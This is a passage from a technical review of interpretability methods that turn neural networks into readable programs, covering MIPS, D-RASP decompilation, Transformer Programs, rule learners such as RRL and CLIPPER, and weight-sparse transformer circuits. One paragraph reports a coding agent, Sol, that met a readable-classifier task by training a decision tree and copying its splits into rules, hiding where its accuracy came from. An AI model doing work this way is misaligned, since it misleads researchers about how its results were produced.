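With their outputs rounded to the nearest whole number, the extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks that have whole-number answers. The other scores were 0.99 for binary addition, 0.98 for balanced parentheses, 0.67 for binary division by 3 and 0.02 for motion in a magnetic field. For five further tasks with fractional answers, such as moving averages and falling bodies, the researchers report only the typical error, which was at most about 0.009.

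Most of the failures seem to have occurred in training, since the extracted programs are about as wrong as the models they came from. For division by 3, the trained model had a mean squared error of 0.220, and squaring the program's typical error of 0.469 also gives 0.220. The two figures are nearly equal for the magnetic field (112 and 112) and for parentheses (0.0208 and 0.0210).

This near-equality also suggests that the researchers compared the programs with the right answers rather than with the models' outputs, though they present the error as a measure of how faithful the extraction is. The distinction hardly matters when model and program are both almost perfect, because they must agree almost everywhere. But on the failed tasks, a program could have the same average error as its model while making different mistakes.

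The benchmark also leaves out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules PySR's operators can't express in a formula of fixed size. The scores therefore measure how well the method works only on tasks whose rules it can express.

### MIPS and recurrent networks

*Weights to Code* compares its results with those of MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which fits code to recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write the networks as

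hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output. MIPS assumes that the hidden state takes only a limited number of distinct values. The network is then a finite-state machine, and two lookup tables describe f and g completely.

The method has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state so that the weights become simpler, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
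3. It looks for bits or whole numbers in the recorded hidden states. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the lookup tables.

The second step, simplification, can determine whether the resulting program is readable. For example, one network outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Without simplification, its program starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixes five variables at every step. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

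For binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the output and the carry. If c and d are the next two digits, the extracted rules are:

```python
next_output = carry ^ c ^ d        # exclusive or
next_carry  = carry + c + d > 1
```

This is the standard method for adding binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't establish whether the network is also correct at every length. The network's benchmark contained only lists of 10 or 20 items, and small inaccuracies in its hidden state could build up over longer ones.

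MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. In some cases the recovered table had a few wrong entries, and one wrong entry is enough to make a search for an exact formula fail. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous values, so MIPS was wrong to assume it was a finite-state machine.

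The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), explains that when the formula search finds nothing, MIPS inserts a formula that returns its first input. The resulting program runs but gives wrong answers, so MIPS can output a program even when the extraction has failed.

MIPS looks more dependable in the *Weights to Code* comparison than it was on its own benchmark. It solved 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks in the comparison (88 per cent), but 52 per cent of the original 62 tasks. The comparison's selection of tasks evidently favours those with short formulas, which suits both methods.

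### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrite each model as a program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then remove as much of the program as they can without changing its predictions.

The rewriting depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, the step that rescales vectors before they enter a component. It subtracts the vector's mean x̄ and divides by a measure of its spread. Since the spread depends on the whole vector, no part of the vector can be followed separately. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with a fixed scale γ′:

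γ(x − x̄)/√(σ² + ε) + β becomes γ′(x − x̄) + β.

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and that the weights determine how to write it. In practice, they learn the scales and accept a small change in behaviour.

The exact program can be enormous because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, the token and its position. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The heads add four new versions of each variable, making five times as many, and splitting the feed-forward part into functions of one variable doubles the total. A four-layer model has 2,000 variables before its last layer. The four heads in that layer each compare every variable with every other, which together takes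 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of the full program's 16,201,616 lines.

Pruning then tests which parts matter. The method replaces the output of a component with a constant wherever another component reads it, and checks how much the model's predictions change. To test many connections at once, it gives each one an adjustable gate and minimises

difference from the original predictions + λ × number of connections kept.

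A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. The researchers never write out all 16 million lines, because they prune large groups of paths first and expand only those that remain. Where possible, they also replace learned matrices with simple operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query".

The four-layer model's program for finding the most frequent character in a string shrank to three lines. The first computes the share of each character in the input, the second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to the same three.

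For copying a string without repeated tokens, the method recovered an induction head. The worked example of a Transformer Program has the same mechanism, but here an ordinary transformer learned it without any constraint on its form.

D-RASP programs are less discrete than Transformer Programs. They keep real-valued attention weights, and each line can contain a large matrix. The sorting task uses 150 different numbers, so a matrix that compares every number with every other has 22,500 entries but counts as part of one line. Library operations replaced only 34 per cent of the select operations in the published programs.

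### Which models Huang and colleagues could decompile

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90 per cent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same prediction as the model at every scored position, so the threshold is stricter for tasks with more scored positions. A program that copied 100 tokens and differed from the model at one position in a thousand, with independent errors, would match on about 90 per cent of inputs. When only one answer is scored, as in finding the most frequent character, a program can differ from the model on one answer in ten and still meet the threshold. The successful decompilations had an average match accuracy of 95 per cent.

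The researchers trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that generalise, meaning models that stay accurate on the longest inputs. At least one model generalised on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could decompile a model for each of those eight. They also trained models on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models generalised on 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded on nine of those 14. In these main experiments, decompilation failed for every model that didn't generalise.

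Repeated training runs weaken this pattern slightly. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, using different random seeds. On a task that interleaves three strings of bits, none of the ten models generalised with the chosen architecture, yet two could be decompiled. On a copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

A short program may exist even when decompilation fails. Decompilation succeeded for balanced brackets with maximum depths of two, four and 12, but failed at depth three because the model depended on ordinary layer normalisation. It seems unlikely that only depth three requires a complicated algorithm.

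### When agreement on familiar inputs breaks down

Match accuracy also depends on which inputs the researchers compare. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on the longest inputs. None could be decompiled when the program had to match the model up to length 150, but three could when it had to match only up to length 50. These three programs describe their models well only on familiar lengths, so they can't explain why the models fail on longer inputs.

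Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, study this problem directly. Two of them, Friedman and Chen, also worked on the Transformer Program. They trained small ordinary transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of ten. They then simplified the keys and queries of one attention layer and compared the simplified models with the originals on three kinds of string:

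- familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, with different bracket types
- new patterns within the same maximum depth
- strings with deeper nesting than any in training.

Reducing the keys and queries to four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often gave different answers. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed only on harder strings. Anyone who tested the simplification only on familiar patterns would have underestimated how well the model generalised.

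Another simplification, which replaced the trained model's soft attention with hard attention, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model matched the original closely on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. There, the original often gave the most weight to the right bracket but still answered wrongly because other brackets also received some weight. A program written with hard attention would hide these errors. Transformer Programs avoid this particular mismatch because the model being converted already uses hard attention.

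The effect also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The effect was largest for a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the code. When they simplified it, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting caused no noticeable drop, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a mismatch.

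These simplified models were not programs, but fitted programs carry the same risk. The Discrete Transformer's formulas and scores both come from sequences of ten items. Huang and colleagues test well beyond the lengths used in training, which is a stronger check. However, they prune their programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens and measure match accuracy over the same range, so how well the programs match at length 300 is unknown.

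### What a constraint still has to offer

Huang and colleagues' results show that ordinary training can produce short programs for several small tasks, so constraining the architecture is not the only way to get them. Because a constraint can restrict what a model learns, it needs an advantage over fitting a program afterwards, such as an exact match between program and model or more reliable training.

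We can't tell from the published success rates whether it does, because the tests differ too much. The last row of the table comes from Lee and colleagues' audit of Transformer Programs.

| Method | Input length | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Transformer | 10 | A score of 1.00 against the right answers, after rounding | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks |
| MIPS | 10 or 20 | 100% accuracy against the right answers | 32 of 62 tasks |
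| D-RASP decompilation | Up to 150 | The same predictions as the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs | 17 of 22 tasks with a generalising model |
| Transformer Program | Up to 8 for the successes | No wrong answer found | 3 of 9 tasks |

Ranking these studies directly would be misleading, as their sorting results show. All ten of Huang and colleagues' sorting models generalised and could be decompiled, whereas Lee and colleagues got one perfect sorting program from about 30 retraining runs. But Huang and colleagues sorted lists without repeated numbers and accepted a 90 per cent match, while Lee and colleagues allowed repeats and required the right answer on every possible input. The first mistake found in Lee and colleagues' sorting program was on six copies of the same symbol, an input that can't occur in Huang and colleagues' task.

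The evidence on reliability is mixed. On three simple tasks, every Discrete Transformer with enough heads and sub-MLPs yielded a successful program with all three random seeds. Huang and colleagues found ordinary transformers less consistent on some tasks. On a counting task, only one of ten models generalised, and it was the only one they could decompile. Transformer Programs were also inconsistent, and only one of Lee and colleagues' five double-histogram models ended with a perfect score.

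The case for exact conversion is stronger because the converter for Transformer Programs works even on a discrete model that has learned its task badly. Decompilation mostly fails on models that don't generalise, whose errors a developer would most want to understand.

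## Accuracy against black-box models

An exact program is less useful if the constraint that guarantees it also makes the model worse at its task. To measure this loss, researchers compare the model with a black-box baseline, which is an unconstrained model trained on the same task. The comparison is fair only if both models are tuned equally. A team that tries 50 settings for its own model and five for the baseline gives its own model ten times as many chances of a lucky result. The models should also be similar in size or amount of training, and each should be trained with several random seeds. The tasks must be hard enough to reveal a difference, since two models that both score 99 per cent on short inputs may differ only on longer ones.

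### From short inputs to longer ones

Friedman and colleagues tested Transformer Programs on seven small algorithmic tasks, with inputs of up to 16 symbols for the two bracket tasks and up to eight for the others. Token accuracy was above 99 per cent on five tasks, 98.40 per cent on double histogram, and 75.69 per cent on frequency ranking.

They then raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from eight to 16 and trained standard transformers for comparison. Both kinds of model lost accuracy, but the Transformer Programs lost much more. In the hardest setting, the programs trailed the standard transformers by over 50 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes the programs as "performing on par with standard Transformers of comparable size", which is not true of these harder tasks.

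The standard transformers were more accurate on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks. Friedman and colleagues suggest that these were exceptions because Transformer Programs have attention heads that can count. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Without the counting heads and other numerical parts, accuracy fell from 100 to 83.20 per cent on histogram and from 98.40 to 55.89 per cent on double histogram.

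Poor tuning of the Transformer Programs is unlikely to explain the gap. Friedman and colleagues tried eight combinations of layers, heads and feed-forward blocks for the Transformer Programs, and chose the other training settings after initial experiments on the same tasks. For the standard transformers, they tried four combinations of layers and heads and took the other settings from the original RASP paper.

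The models had similar numbers of layers and heads but different numbers of weights. In a standard transformer with vectors of 256 numbers and eight heads per layer, each head normally has 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 weights. A Transformer Program head with 16 possible values has 256 matching scores, plus the scores for its gates. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore be due to Transformer Programs having fewer weights rather than being discrete.

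### Names and topics in real text

Transformer Programs did better on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported names that are right) and recall (the share of real names that the model finds).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
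| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The standard transformer was a weak baseline, scoring only 4.3 points higher than a method that ignores context and gives each word its most common label. Both transformers started from GloVe vectors, which represent words by the other words that appear near them in a large body of text, but learned everything else from about 14,000 sentences. Their vocabulary included only the 10,000 most common words, and every other word was replaced with the same "unknown" token, which hides many names. The comparison therefore does not cover language models such as BERT, which learn from far more text before being trained on the task.

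The Transformer Program again had the advantage in tuning, with 54 combinations of settings against 18 for the standard transformer. However, Friedman and colleagues could pick the standard transformer's best checkpoint from up to 100 epochs, while they scored the Transformer Program only at the end of training.

Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment in "Adaptive Transformer Programs" and got an F1 of 75.8 for the original kind of Transformer Program and 75.1 for their own. Their standard transformer scored 66.6, almost the same as the method that ignores context. Transformer Programs have therefore outscored a standard transformer in both experiments, but the standard transformer was weak each time.

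Both papers also tested the models on classifying questions by topic (TREC), film reviews as positive or negative (MR), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and news by topic (AG News). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The word-count method is a simple classifier that ignores word order.

| Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (2023) | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
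| Standard transformer (2023) | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Transformer Program (2023) | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Standard transformer (2025) | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Transformer Program (2025) | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Adaptive Transformer Program (2025) | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

On MR and Subj, counting words works about as well as any transformer, so these datasets barely test whether a model can combine information from different positions. Question classification is a better test, because the 2023 transformers beat word counts by more than ten points. On that task, the standard transformer led the interpretable one by 3.0 points in the 2023 paper but trailed by 0.8 in the 2025 paper, mainly because its score was 5.2 points lower. That drop is larger than any difference between the transformers within either paper.

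### Disputed gains from Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues also reran the original method on the algorithmic tasks and compared it with their own. The table shows token accuracy in per cent, with the original paper's scores for reference.

| Task | Original paper | Rerun of original | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
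| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 |
| Dyck 1 | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 |
| Dyck 2 | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 |

The largest gain, 25 points on double histogram, depends on a poor result in the rerun. The adaptive version's 91.81 per cent is lower than the 98.40 per cent in the original paper. Friedman and colleagues chose the best of five seeds, while Lai-Dang and colleagues give one score per task and no spread across seeds. Lee and colleagues' baseline models for this task differed only in their seeds, yet they got between 32.0 and 97.5 per cent of whole answers right. The rerun also seems to have used 10,000 training examples instead of 16,000. An unlucky seed or the smaller dataset could explain much of the apparent gain.

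Lai-Dang and colleagues tested their three changes separately on frequency ranking. Mixed attention alone raised accuracy from 76.44 to 77.34 per cent. The switch to Sparsemax alone lowered it to 73.61, and the position information alone left it almost unchanged at 76.26. All three together raised it to 80.80. A separate table lists the complete system's scores under mixed attention, so it is not evidence that mixed attention alone produced the whole gain on double histogram.

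On longer inputs with more symbols, the adaptive version kept 87.6 per cent accuracy on sorting but fell to 59.35 per cent on reversal. Lai-Dang and colleagues report that it beat standard transformers on sorting at every size they tried, whereas standard transformers had beaten Transformer Programs in the original study. The adaptive method may explain the difference, but the standard transformers in the later paper may also have been weaker than those in the original, as they were on text.

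Lee and colleagues implemented the adaptive method themselves and tested it on frequency ranking. Across five seeds, it scored between 60.13 and 68.91 per cent, with a mean of 64.98. The original method scored between 80.90 and 82.40 per cent, with a mean of 81.78. Both methods used the same numbers of layers, heads, feed-forward blocks and requested examples. Every adaptive model did worse than every original one, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the result.

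Several differences from the 2025 experiment could explain it:

- Lee and colleagues used four layers with 16 heads each, while Lai-Dang and colleagues searched among models with two or three layers and four or eight heads.
- Lai-Dang and colleagues used weight decay and limited the size of each gradient, two common ways of stabilising training. Lee and colleagues do not list either among their settings.
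- The 2025 paper does not give the temperatures at which the switch to Sparsemax starts and ends, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose them.
- The inputs may have differed. The main text of the 2025 paper gives a maximum length of eight for frequency ranking, but its appendix lists a length and vocabulary of 16.
- Lee and colleagues normally score the hard model. The 2025 paper does not explain whether its scores come from the hard model or from a network that still mixes two kinds of attention.

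The failed replication shows that the adaptive method's gains don't carry over reliably to another implementation, though it doesn't prove that the method is worse. The original method's mean of 81.78 per cent is also slightly higher than the adaptive version's best published score, which suggests that a larger model could bring a similar gain without the new mechanisms.

### Whether the program exists and whether training finds it

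A constrained model may be less accurate than a black box because no program within the constraints solves the task, or because training fails to find one. Hand-written reference programs help distinguish these explanations.

Lee and colleagues' program for adding two n-digit numbers needs n + 2 layers, so ten-digit numbers would take 12. It first labels each column of digits. A column generates a carry if its digits add up to ten or more, passes one on if they add up to nine, and blocks one if they add up to eight or less. In 99 + 01, the units column generates a carry and the tens column passes it on, which gives 100. Carries move through n layers, and a final step adds them to the digit sums. Lee and colleagues do not claim that n + 2 is the minimum, so a shallower program may exist.

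Their program for frequency ranking needs only two layers but a huge lookup table. Breaking ties requires testing whether one position comes before another. An attention head can test whether two values are equal, but its matching rule can't directly test their order. The program therefore collects the count and first position of every symbol and looks up the answer in the table. The table grows roughly as N to the power V, where N is the length of the input and V is the number of symbols. It has about 262,000 entries for N = 8 and V = 6, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for N = V = 16.

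The feed-forward blocks in Friedman and colleagues' trained models each read only two variables, so they could not hold such a table. The reference program therefore doesn't show that a trained model of the usual design can rank symbols correctly. Poor scores on this task could come from the design, the training, or both.

The reference programs for the bracket tasks have six layers, but the models in Lee and colleagues' main experiment had at most four, so they also trained six-layer models. On Dyck 1, the best of five seeds got 97.55 per cent of whole answers right, compared with 98.60 per cent for the best shallower model. On Dyck 2, one seed got 96.50 per cent, slightly above the shallower model's 95.75 per cent, but the other four scored below 92 per cent. Extra depth alone was not enough, although Lee and colleagues note that a trained model also needs variables and lookup tables large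 enough to contain the reference solution.

Friedman and colleagues give the clearest evidence of a training failure. A Transformer Program with two layers and one attention head per layer can reverse any sequence whose length its variables can represent. The first head finds the end of the sequence, a feed-forward block subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the symbol at the resulting position. But with 16 symbols and a maximum length of 16, training from a random start reached only about 24 per cent token accuracy.

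They then set parts of the correct solution by hand before training and left the rest random. "Variables" in the table means which variables a component reads.

| Parts set by hand | Token accuracy with three seeds (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| Variables and matching rules of both heads, variables of the feed-forward block | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| All of these except the feed-forward block's variables | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
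| All except the first head's matching rule | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| All except the first head's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| All except the second head's matching rule | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| All except the second head's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

The feed-forward block's internal weights always started at random, so training could learn the subtraction. It had much more trouble with attention. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model fails if even one attention component starts at random. Their results are a little better than that, because the first head's matching rule made less difference than the other three attention components. In the three cases that failed badly, training did not learn the one missing component even though the rest of the solution was already in place. These runs lasted 100 epochs instead of the usual 250, so longer training might have helped.

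Friedman and colleagues infer that training is the main obstacle on the algorithmic tasks. They acknowledge that their restricted components may be less expressive than a standard transformer's. The same analysis isn't possible for news reports or film reviews, because nobody has a reference program for them.

### Training rules by gradient descent

Models that learn rules from tables of data face the same difficulty in training discrete choices. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Its first layer turns numbers such as age into yes-or-no conditions by comparing them with randomly chosen limits. The next layers join conditions with AND or OR to form rules. The final layer adds up weights for the rules that apply, and these weights remain ordinary numbers, as in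 a Transformer Program's classifier.

During training, each possible connection has a weight w between 0 and 1. If hⱼ is the truth value of condition j, the continuous versions of AND and OR are

AND = Πⱼ (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ)) and OR = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − wⱼhⱼ).

A condition with weight 0 has no effect, and a false condition with weight 1 makes the whole AND false. But products of many numbers below 1 become tiny. If 100 conditions each contribute a factor of 0.9, the product v is about 0.00003, and the gradients that training needs are similarly small. Wang and colleagues replace v with 1/(1 − log v), which raises this value to about 0.09 but still gives 0 for false and 1 for true.

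A method called Gradient Grafting trains the rules. At each step, the discrete version of the model, with every connection either on or off, produces the prediction. The method computes how that prediction should change to reduce the loss, then passes this signal back through the continuous version to adjust the weights. As with the hard-choice training of logic gates, there is no rounding step at the end that could reduce accuracy.

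Wang and colleagues report that RRL outperformed competing interpretable methods on nine small and four large datasets. A later paper, *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), describes RRL's current design as limited to structured data.

### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write the rules directly. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system called CLIPPER on top of SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. In each round, CLIPPER shows the language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule as a short Python function. It tests the rule on all the training data and gives it the weight

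α = ½ log[(p + ε)/(q + ε)],

where p and q are the shares of total example weight in the positive and negative examples that the rule covers, and ε is a small constant. A rule with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.55. CLIPPER then reduces the weight of the covered positive examples and increases that of the covered negative ones, so later rounds concentrate on what the rules still get wrong. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the matching rules and a default value. It makes no calls to the language model, so the rules are the whole model and nothing needs converting.

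The researchers tested CLIPPER on eight tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting re-arrest, income and strokes. When both systems had 1,200 training examples and were limited to 100 examples per round, CLIPPER got 22.5 per cent of test cases wrong and SLIPPER 23.4 per cent. CLIPPER improved further when its prompt included hints listing the best single condition for each column of the full training data. The table shows average error rates in per cent. The second column leaves out one dataset that was too small.

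| Method | 250 examples | 1,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Boosted stumps | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| SLIPPER with all data | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| CORELS | 24.3 | 23.0 |

Two other baselines, RuleFit and boosted stumps, did slightly better than SLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues call their strongest. RuleFit combines up to 30 rules with a linear formula, and boosted stumps combine 15 trees that each split the data once. CLIPPER with hints was about as accurate as these two. With 2,000 examples, SLIPPER again made fewer errors than CLIPPER (21.3 per cent against 21.6) and used fewer rules (8.9 on average against 16.0).

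CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. On five datasets of spam and reviews, with 750 training examples each, its average error was 14.8 per cent, compared with 21.3 for the best tree-based baseline and 26.0 for SLIPPER. One dataset of YouTube comments raised SLIPPER's average error. On that dataset, SLIPPER's error rose from 26.7 to 34.0 per cent as the training set grew from 50 to 750 examples, and the tree-based baseline beat CLIPPER.

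The language model may have seen these public datasets during training, so the researchers added a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared only after its training cutoff. CLIPPER still had the lowest error, but its lead over SLIPPER was only 1.5 points (6.9 against 8.4 per cent). General knowledge also helped with the tables. When the researchers replaced column and category names with meaningless codes, average error with 250 examples rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent.

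The main comparisons include no black-box model, such as a random forest or a neural network, and the language model never classifies the examples directly. The results show which methods find better rules but not how the rules' accuracy compares with a black-box model's, so they don't test Rudin's argument that interpretable models need not lose accuracy on structured data.

Kumar and colleagues also asked general-purpose coding agents to write readable classifiers from 250 examples. The most accurate agent, Sol, had an average error rate of 20.7 per cent on seven datasets, compared with CLIPPER's 23.5 per cent on the same runs. But in 10 of its 24 runs across all eight datasets, Sol installed standard machine-learning software. In one of those runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into if-then rules. When the researchers forbade it to use or write a learning algorithm,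 its error rate rose to 22.9 per cent. Much of its lead therefore came from conventional algorithms, though this was not apparent from the finished rules.

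## Readable language models and how close they come to programs

A language model needs grammar, factual knowledge and much else to predict the next token of ordinary text or code. Nobody expects a short program to do all of this, so researchers who want a readable language model aim for something less than a complete program. Some look for small, understandable mechanisms inside a model that stays mostly unexplained. Others build the model from operations with a fixed meaning, such as "A and not B". Both approaches describe parts of the model without producing code that reproduces all its predictions.

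### Removing most of the weights

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream, meaning every number in the vector at its position. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

After every training step, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the share it keeps, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The pattern of connections is therefore discrete, and it needs no rounding at the end because training enforces it. The remaining weights, the activations and the attention patterns stay continuous.

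Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part responsible for one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. Their circuits consist of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and the nonzero weights that connect them. Like the pruning of D-RASP programs, the search balances accuracy against size. It does this by adding a penalty to the task loss for every node it keeps.

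The search switches a node off by freezing it at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). The target is usually a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

### How one circuit closes a string

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

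1. An early feed-forward layer computes two numbers from the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
3. The query at the last position is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second number to the last position. A positive number favours a double closing mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

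The explanation of this circuit could easily be written as a few lines of Python, but those lines would be the researchers' summary rather than the output of an exact converter. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses only nine of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training data, some but not all kept the same meaning.

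A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. The average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

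The researchers interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed some surplus nodes by hand. The researchers themselves judged these circuits to be understandable. For all 20 tasks, they measured only circuit size.

### Small circuits can misdescribe the model

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. Performance stayed at the target level when they froze everything outside a circuit, but dropped severely when they froze only the circuit.

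These tests show that a circuit matters, but not that it works the same way inside the full model. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent and replaces supposedly irrelevant values with others from the training data. If the explanation is correct, neither change should affect the result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

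They also tested how discrete the circuits were by restricting every node to two values. This often worked, but not for all tasks. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, needs three values to distinguish no list, a flat list and a nested list. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but generally made the nodes harder to reduce to two values, so a smaller circuit is not necessarily closer to a logical program.

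Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was weaker on a third. Drori also tried a nonsense task, in which the word after a short clause had to be "is" if the clause contained a male name and "when" if it contained a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, but the search can assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use by choosing which nodes to switch off.

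Another of Drori's tests showed the same problem on a sensible task. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by checking the first name, or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits had learned the second rule, which the full model clearly wasn't following.

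Drori set unwanted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this produced smaller circuits, but suspects that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful. The results count against the search method rather than sparse training. They also weaken the 16-fold comparison, since it is unclear how large faithful circuits would be. The explanation of the bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model.

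### Cost and links to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little when the zeros are scattered. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

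Because of this inefficiency, Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They instead tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, meaning an ordinary model with few zero weights. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. Training rewards accurate translation and good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

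In one experiment, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The two models therefore seem to represent these features in related ways, but the experiment doesn't show that the sparse circuit describes all the steps in the dense model.

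Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices and search for circuits in those factors, without training a second model. Like the decompilation of ordinary transformers into RASP, this method requires no constraint during the original training.

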